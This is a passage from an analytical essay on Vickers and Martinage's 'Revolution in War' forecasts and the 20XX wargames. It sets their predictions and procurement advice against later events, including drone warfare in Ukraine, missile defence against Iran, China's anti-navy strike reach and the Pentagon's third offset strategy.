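None of the six competitions is directly about whether machines will replace crews. They are therefore more useful for telling the first future from the second than for identifying the third. They could favour unmanned systems indirectly, for example if area denial forced aircraft to fly farther and stay up longer than a pilot can endure.

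Vickers had already suggested in 1996 that the contest between hiders and finders might do more than anything else to determine how theatre wars were fought up to 2025. For example, a defender may first detect a carrier group a few hundred kilometres off its coast with an over-the-horizon radar, which bounces its signals off the upper atmosphere and gives only a rough position. Other sensors must then tell the carrier from its escorts and from merchant ships, and someone must pass an up-to-date position to a missile battery.

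Delay protects the fleet at every step. A carrier moving at 30 knots covers about 55 kilometres in an hour, so an hour-old report leaves it anywhere within a circle of nearly 10,000 square kilometres. The missile's flight time matters much less. Bombers could launch the Soviet Kh-22 from 400 kilometres away, and it flew at almost four times the speed of sound, so it arrived in about six minutes. The carrier could move only about five kilometres in that time, and the missile had its own radar for the final search.

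The Soviet navy had plenty of missiles. Each of its Oscar-class submarines carried 24 that could reach a carrier 500 kilometres away. But CSBA thinks finding and tracking the carriers precisely enough probably remained a problem until the end of the Cold War. None of the radar satellites the Soviets built for this lasted more than 135 days in orbit.

The fleet can make itself harder to find by keeping radio silence, spreading out, using decoys, and jamming or destroying the defender's sensors. It must also find the missiles on the coast, which may be on trucks that move after firing, like the Iraqi launchers that largely escaped American aircraft in 1991. If the defender can still find the fleet, the carrier must stay so far out that its aircraft can do little over land. If the fleet can stay hidden, or break the link between sensor and missile, it can come closer, and the defender's large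 stock of missiles is of little use.

The fleet's survival could also depend on satellites, computer attacks and missile defence, so the six competitions overlap a good deal. On missile defence, Watts believes that guided weapons favour the attacker, because one or two hits are usually enough and an attacker can generally fire enough missiles at once to get that many past the defences. He thinks powerful lasers could reverse this advantage because they hit at the speed of light.

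### War in the air, on land and at sea

"The Revolution in War" predicts how the three traditional kinds of war could change as these competitions develop. In the air, stealthy unmanned aircraft with much longer range could replace crewed fighters of limited range built to defeat other aircraft. On land, armoured forces could lose their leading place to lighter, stealthier units that depend heavily on information and robots. At sea, "anti-navy" weapons could give coastal states some control over the surface out to several hundred miles. Navies would then rely more on submarines and on small, stealthy, networked ships.

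Vickers and Martinage also expected new forms of war in space, information systems and biology. They mention weapons that use radio-frequency energy to damage electronics, and "designer" biological agents.

The prediction about war at sea is the best supported, because a surface ship has no terrain to hide behind and the Soviet navy had already built most of what an anti-navy force needs. The prediction about land war is weaker. In the Gulf War, the American M1 tank was nearly immune to the best shells of Iraq's Soviet-built T-72s, even at close range, and destroyed T-72s from 3,000 metres or more. CSBA argued in 2010 that heavy armour would remain valuable in cities and mountains, where sensors miss a great deal. A lighter force depends on knowing where the enemy is and suffers more when it is wrong.

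### Biddle, Gray and Conetta

Stephen Biddle, a military analyst, disputes the first premise. He argued in 2005 that none of the proposed definitions identifies a single period of revolutionary change in conventional war since 1918. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, he accepts that weapons have become steadily more lethal since about 1900, but argues that armies had found an answer by 1918, which he calls the "modern system". Troops use cover and concealment, spread out, suppress the enemy with fire, and move in small independent units that combine different arms. Commanders defend in depth and keep reserves. An army that does this well suffers much less from new technology than one that doesn't. On this view, the Iraqi army's weaknesses explain its losses as much as American bombs do.

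CSBA replied that Biddle avoids having to explain nuclear weapons by limiting his claim to conventional war. This doesn't help Vickers and Martinage much, because the revolution they describe is also conventional. A better reply is that aircraft carriers replaced battleships as the main naval weapon in the Second World War. That change closely fits their definition of a revolution, and ships could not escape it by taking cover. On land, the dispute is partly about whether dispersed troops can hide. The modern system would fail if sensors could reliably find them, but by 2004 no war had shown that sensors could.

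Colin Gray (2006), in *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare*, objects on different grounds. He considers war in six contexts: political, strategic, social-cultural, economic, technological and geographical. He argues that politics gives a war its meaning, so a force that excels at one way of fighting may still do badly in a war that calls for another. He adds that every revolutionary change sets off a search for antidotes, which eventually succeeds. The first point has some force against the monograph, which came out while American troops were fighting an insurgency in Iraq, because none of the six competitions deals with insurgency directly. Watts, who is much more sympathetic to the idea of a revolution, doubts that precision strikes from a distance could help much in tracking down the leaders of terrorist networks.

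The monograph does allow for antidotes, however. The "revolution within the revolution" is a future in which competitors have found some, and the competition over coercion concerns political will as much as weapons. Gray accepts that the concept of revolutionary change is useful. He had argued in 2002 that scholars invent such revolutions, since someone has to decide where each period begins and ends. Watts answered that people can argue endlessly about when the Russian Revolution began without doubting that it took place. Political context can decide whether a better way of fighting wins a particular war, but commanders still have to deal with accurate missiles when their ships are within range.

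Carl Conetta (2006), in *We Can See Clearly Now*, a study for the Project on Defense Alternatives, argues that such revolutions are very hard to forecast. His main case is France before 1940. France spent a larger share of its national product on defence between the wars than any other power and was building mechanized divisions from 1935, though historians often treat it as a country that refused to change. Its air force embraced a revolutionary idea, long-range bombing, and then spent years arguing with the army and the government over whether to support ground troops instead. France had 4,360 modern military aircraft worldwide, but in the 1940 battle the French, British, Belgians and Dutch together flew only 1,610 combat aircraft against Germany's 3,270.

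Conetta also doubts that the Germans saw the future more clearly. They took greater risks, and they adopted their bold plan of attack only after the Belgians had obtained the original, more cautious one. Following a visionary such as Charles de Gaulle, then an advocate of armoured warfare, might not have saved France either. De Gaulle wanted divisions with almost twice as many tanks as the German ones, and Conetta thinks France would have had too few of these divisions and found them too clumsy. A country must also guess which war it will fight. Germany neglected aircraft carriers, but this did it little harm in the war it chose to start.

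The best reply comes from Conetta's own conclusion, where he admits that keeping existing forces is also a bet on the future, and possibly a riskier one when the world is changing quickly. Vickers and Martinage at least described three futures instead of betting everything on one forecast. But a defence secretary has to decide which aircraft and ships to buy, and that is harder with three futures than with one. Conetta advises building prototypes and trial units of several kinds, letting them compete in exercises, and putting off large commitments while uncertainty is greatest.

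## The forecasts and recommendations against the later record

The 20XX games were about warfare in about 2025–2030, so their forecasts can now be compared with recent events. In the 2001 report on the games, Vickers and Martinage also worked backwards from that future to recommend what the Pentagon should buy by about 2013. These recommendations are easier to check than the forecasts because it is clear whether the Pentagon bought a given weapon.

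### What the Pentagon bought

| Advice in 2001 | What the Pentagon did |
|---|---|
| Buy more B-2 stealth bombers and start research on a successor for 2020–2025 | Bought no more, and 19 of the 21 remain. The successor, the B-21, first flew in November 2023. |
| Speed up stealthy unmanned combat aircraft for the Air Force and Navy | Ended the joint programme in 2006. The Navy's X-47B landed on a carrier in 2013 but never entered service. Two new Air Force prototypes flew in 2025. |
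| Develop stealthy transport and tanker aircraft | Has announced none in service |
| Convert up to eight ballistic-missile submarines to carry cruise missiles | Converted four |
| Fully fund exoskeletons | Paid for research but has no powered combat suit in regular use |
| Restore funding for a space-based radar that tracks moving targets | Cancelled a successor programme in 2008 and later returned to the idea |
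| Question the Crusader howitzer | Cancelled it in 2002 |
| Consider buying fewer Comanche helicopters | Cancelled it in 2004 |

The Pentagon dropped both weapons that Vickers and Martinage doubted and built few of those they recommended. Neither result reveals much about their influence. The Crusader already had many critics, and the report gave it a single sentence. Vickers and Martinage expected the 2003 budget to pay for the first four submarine conversions, so the Pentagon was following its existing plans when it carried those out. It did not adopt their suggestion to convert four more.

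The later use of the submarines and bombers supports the report's advice, whether or not anyone followed it. Each converted submarine carries up to 154 cruise missiles, about 70 per cent of the Tomahawks in a carrier battlegroup of 2001. In March 2011 one of them, USS *Florida*, fired more than 90 at Libya. The report had also argued that stealthy bombers could carry the heavy bombs needed against deeply buried targets. In June 2025 seven B-2s did this at Iran's underground enrichment plants, in a one-night raid that required more than a third of the fleet.

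The exoskeleton forecast failed. The suit was the players' favourite ground weapon, and it still does not exist in the form they used. Vickers and Martinage thought a robust suit might reach soldiers by 2010–2015 and that most of the technology was close at hand, except possibly energy storage. US Special Operations Command ran its own armoured-suit programme from 2013 to 2019 and ended it without a suit ready for combat.

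The report was rightly much more sceptical about the Army's planned 20-ton combat vehicle. In 2001 the Army wanted to field it by 2008, but Vickers and Martinage predicted that the programme would either slip well beyond 2010 or produce a poor design. According to CSBA, Defense Secretary Robert Gates recommended cancelling the vehicles in April 2009, partly because he doubted that better information could make up for thinner armour.

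### The price of a small drone

Prototypes of bird-sized drones typically cost $20,000–50,000 each in 2001, and Vickers and Martinage reported that large-scale production might bring the cost down to $1,000–5,000. In today's money, that range is very roughly $1,900–9,000.

The forecast was about right for American prices but too high for Ukrainian ones. A basic Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot wearing video goggles flies into a target, costs about $400–500. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme planned in late 2025 to pay about $5,000 each for its first 30,000 small attack drones, and about $2,300 each once orders had grown.

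The forecast concerned aircraft no more than 15 centimetres across, and most FPV drones are larger, so the comparison isn't exact. The Black Hornet, a military helicopter drone about 17 centimetres long, is closer in size, but complete systems have cost tens of thousands of dollars. Consumer electronics made the larger drones cheap, while very small ones are still a specialist product.

Vickers and Martinage got the price of small drones roughly right but did not foresee how armies would use them at that price. They expected small drones to scout, jam sensors, relay messages and mark valuable targets, and they mentioned lethal attacks only as a possibility for tiny ground robots. The main strike drones in the games were large, stealthy aircraft that returned to base.

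### Nuclear weapons and the safety of the homeland

The designers assumed that nuclear weapons would keep great-power wars limited and largely protect each side's home territory. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bomber bases across Russia with 117 small drones that its agents had hidden in trucks and driven close to the airfields. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. Some of the aircraft could carry nuclear weapons. Ukrainian troops had also invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held part of it for months. Russia did not respond to either operation with nuclear weapons.

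These attacks show that a nuclear arsenal does not make a country's territory safe from attack. But they are a weaker test of the games' assumption, which concerned wars between two nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia was already bombing its cities, so Ukraine had less reason to hold back. The United States was more cautious, keeping its own forces out of the war and not letting Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia until November 2024.

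India and Pakistan are a closer match because both have nuclear weapons. In May 2025 they attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days, hitting air bases, and then agreed to a ceasefire. The war stayed limited, as the designers would have expected, even though it included strikes on bases at home. The games had also allowed some limited strikes on homelands. Four days of fighting can't show whether such limits would last through months of war between the United States and China.

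Both countries are preparing for attacks on the American homeland. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes how the Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon penetrated critical American infrastructure, which could let China disrupt US forces in a war. Erickson (2025), in *The Pentagon's New China Report*, also highlights "conventional" intercontinental ballistic missiles, which carry non-nuclear warheads and could hit an American base. The defenders might not know that such a missile was non-nuclear until it landed.

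### Missile attack and defence

The designers also assumed that attackers could fire enough missiles to exhaust the interceptors available in one part of a theatre. Recent wars support this assumption better than the claim that defences would not change a campaign.

In April 2024 Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them. That October Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles, and satellite images showed some 30 impacts at one Israeli air base. During the twelve-day war of June 2025 Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles, and Israel said it stopped about 86 per cent of them. Israel's defences did much to keep its aircraft flying and to spare most of the country serious damage.

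According to press reports, American forces fired more than 100 THAAD interceptors in those twelve days, perhaps a quarter of the stock. Tucker (2026), in *US doesn’t have enough interceptors for war with China*, reports that the Iran war and years of neglect have greatly reduced American supplies of key missiles, and that experts think current efforts to replace them don't go far enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argues that the depleted American arsenal can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. That claim depends on what Chinese leaders believe, which is much harder to establish than the size of a stockpile.

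Iran was also a weaker attacker than the opponent in the games. Its missiles were not stealthy, and Israeli aircraft destroyed launchers throughout the June 2025 war. China could fire more missiles, and more accurate ones, from safer territory. The designers' assumption therefore looks sound for a long war against China, even though a country with good defences can withstand a shorter attack by a weaker enemy.

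### Hiding aircraft and soldiers

The last fixed assumption was that stealth would still work. In 2010 CSBA doubted this for aircraft. Designers shape stealthy aircraft mainly against the short-wavelength radars that guide missiles, so radars with longer wavelengths are more likely to detect them. Those radars had been too imprecise to aim a weapon, but digital electronics were improving them. Passive systems, such as the Czech VERA-E, detect aircraft from the television, mobile-phone and other signals that bounce off them. Since computing power was doubling about every two years and aircraft shapes were improving much more slowly, CSBA expected missiles to defeat penetrating aircraft almost every time in the "not-too-distant future".

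This has not happened in the wars fought so far. The Pentagon said it knew of no shots at the B-2s that attacked Iran in June 2025. But Israel had spent more than a week destroying Iranian air defences beforehand, so the raid is weak evidence of how a B-2 would fare against intact Chinese defences. CSBA acknowledged that a firm answer would depend on secret data. It also noted that officials who could see the data still planned to buy 2,443 F-35 stealth fighters.

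The evidence about soldiers is much stronger. By 2025 drones watched the front in Ukraine almost continuously, and anything that moved within 10 to 15 kilometres of it was in danger. Russian infantry often advanced in groups of two to four, on foot or on motorcycles. Both armies moved supplies at night or with small ground robots, and tanks spent much of their time under cover. The 20XX players had acted in much the same way, scattering their troops, leaving heavy vehicles behind and trying to finish every exposed action before enemy weapons arrived.

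Soldiers have survived under these conditions, so hiding is still possible, but having to hide has made attacks very slow. The players had expected small, hidden groups to open the way for larger forces. In Ukraine such groups can slip between enemy positions, but larger forces have rarely been able to follow.

CSBA had described something similar in 2010, when it reported John Stillion's idea that precision weapons might lead to a period like 1870–1914. New industrial weapons brought quick victories in the first wars of that period but caused a stalemate in 1914, when both sides had them. The comparison assumes that neither side can destroy the other's sensors and targeting networks, and neither side has managed to in Ukraine.

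### The end of the monopoly

In 2004 Vickers and Martinage thought the American monopoly could come under threat within two decades. In 2010 CSBA judged that it was already ending. China was testing a version of the DF-21 ballistic missile designed to hit aircraft carriers, and missiles of this family could already reach the American air base at Kadena in Japan. CSBA thought the US military would have to adapt within fifteen to twenty years, or by 2025–2030.

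The evidence in 2010 was still limited. China had deployed no more than 80–90 DF-21s of all types, and the commander of US forces in the Pacific said in December that China had not yet tested the complete anti-ship system over water against a moving ship. But in 2007 China had destroyed one of its own satellites at an altitude of about 535 miles, on its fourth attempt. This mattered because nearly all American guided bombs needed precise target locations, which often came through satellites.

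The 2001 games forecast the reach of Chinese strikes very well. They gave their Chinese-style opponent the ability to find and sink most ordinary warships within "a few thousand kilometers" of its coast. The Pentagon's latest report, from December 2025, says Chinese strikes could reach 1,500–2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800–3,700 kilometres) and, in large enough numbers, could seriously disrupt the American presence in an Asian war. During 2024 China practised attacks on targets at sea and on land and on US forces in the Pacific.

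China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it is still unknown whether it could find a moving fleet in wartime and keep tracking it while the fleet attacked Chinese sensors. The Pentagon also has some reason to describe its main rival as formidable when it asks Congress for money. But the same report includes less flattering evidence, such as the widespread removal of Chinese generals and admirals, which Erickson lists among its main points in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025).

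The monopoly has therefore ended in the western Pacific. The United States probably still leads at global range, since China's strength depends heavily on fighting near its own coast, but the resources behind that lead are shrinking. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reports a Washington consultancy's finding that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States.

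Wars involving smaller powers have tested the forecast about anti-navy weapons. Ukraine had almost no large warships when it sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* with shore-based missiles in April 2022. It then used missiles and explosive drone boats to drive most of the Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea and reopen its own ports to shipping. The Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, and many companies rerouted their vessels around Africa. American carriers and destroyers stayed in the area and shot down most of the missiles and drones fired at them.

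Coastal forces can therefore control trade and defeat a poorly defended navy, as the monograph predicted, but they have not yet driven off a well-defended one. The Houthis had far fewer missiles and much poorer sensors than China, so the American success in the Red Sea is weak evidence that the US Navy would do as well in a war over Taiwan.

In 2010 CSBA also forecast that cheap, short-range guided weapons would spread to small states and armed groups, a development the 20XX games had largely missed. American thinking in the 1990s had concentrated on long-range weapons. In 2006 the Lebanese movement Hezbollah had fired about 4,000 rockets at Israel, nearly all unguided, and CSBA warned that guided ones could do far more damage. FPV drones have since given small units this kind of accuracy for a few hundred dollars.

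### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. By comparison, Work and Brimley cite a Pentagon inventory of 10,964 unmanned aircraft in 2013. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that small drones caused 60–70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60–80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Drones still cause most of the equipment losses partly because they cost so little that Ukraine can afford to lose many of them.

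Very few of these drones choose their own targets, and a person normally flies them. Some models have software that locks on to the target the pilot selects and steers the last few hundred metres, when jamming is most likely to cut the radio link. Others trail a fibre-optic cable, which resists jamming without any autonomy. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that automating the final approach could raise the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. She found that full autonomy was still a goal, not normal practice. Ukraine therefore still needs a huge number of pilots to operate all its unmanned weapons.

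Supporters of the view that this is a revolution can point to changes in tactics and organisation as well as the number of drones. Massed armour led the attack for most of the past century, but it has become almost unusable near the Ukrainian front. Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned forces in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. By Vickers and Martinage's definition, a good case can be made that the tank has become "subordinate" in this war.

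Stephen Biddle renewed his objection in "Back in the Trenches", a 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that tank losses in Ukraine were similar to those in the world wars. Some offensives had failed against deep, well-prepared defences and others had broken through weak ones, much as in 1917 or 1944. In his view, how well each army used cover, dispersion and reserves still mattered most.

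Biddle wrote before drones became the main cause of losses, and the fighting since then has weakened his case. No large armoured attack has broken through a defended front as Ukraine's did near Kharkiv in September 2022. But his explanation still accounts for a good deal, because minefields, artillery, shortages of infantry and the failure of either side to control the air would have slowed attacks even without drones. An air force that could destroy drone workshops, command posts and supply routes behind the front might also bring back movement.

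The war in Ukraine has probably brought a revolution in short-range land combat, but not yet the successor revolution that Vickers and Martinage described, in which unmanned systems dominate war as a whole. Infantry still hold ground, and crewed aircraft still drop many of the heaviest bombs. Artillery, which the 20XX designers expected to largely disappear at short range, still fires thousands of shells a day.

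### From the games to the "third offset"

Some of the games' influence is well documented. In *20YY*, Work and Brimley trace the games to Vickers' 1993 paper and call them a great success within the Office of Net Assessment. They take their definition of a military regime from "The Revolution in War", along with the idea that a revolution often has one "defining battle", and they choose the Gulf War as such a battle. They also apply Vickers' idea of a contest between hiders and finders to the American hunt for terrorists, in which finding a person usually took much longer than killing one.

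Work and Brimley get one important point wrong in *20YY*. They write that players and observers had "concluded" by the end of the series that nuclear restraint, strong offence and stealth would shape future war, but Vickers and Martinage had fixed all three in advance. A reader of *20YY* would think that five years of games had confirmed these ideas.

*20YY* came closer than the games to predicting what happened in Ukraine, though it had the advantage of being written thirteen years later. Work and Brimley expected civilian industry to drive progress in robotics and computing, and cheap unmanned systems to make numbers important again. They also warned that irregular forces could make simple guided weapons by packing explosives into commercial drones.

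The paper mattered because Work became Deputy Secretary of Defense a few months after it appeared. He led the "third offset strategy", an effort to regain a technological lead over China and Russia, as the United States had tried to do against the Soviet Union. CNAS, which published *20YY*, later described the paper as the intellectual foundation of the strategy. CNAS has an interest in saying so, but the connection is hard to doubt because Work co-wrote the paper and led the strategy.

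In October 2014, Martinage proposed his own offset strategy in *Toward a New Offset Strategy*. He wanted the United States to answer its rivals' growing missile forces with its strengths in unmanned systems and automation, long-range stealthy aircraft, undersea warfare, and the engineering of complex systems. The first three were also central to the 2001 advice on what to buy. According to CSBA's summary, he warned that overseas bases, forward naval forces, non-stealthy aircraft and satellites were vulnerable, dangers that had also appeared in the games. His list of American strengths does not include exoskeletons or other ground weapons.

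It is less clear who influenced whom in 2014. Martinage had served under Work at the Navy, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Pentagon officials suggested Work had strongly influenced the study. Brimley and Martinage both testified in December 2014 at the House Subcommittee on Seapower and Projection Forces' hearing *The Role of Maritime and Air Power in DoD's Third Offset Strategy*. The ideas clearly passed from the games into an official strategy through a few people who had known one another for years. None of this shows that the Pentagon bought a particular aircraft or submarine because of the games.
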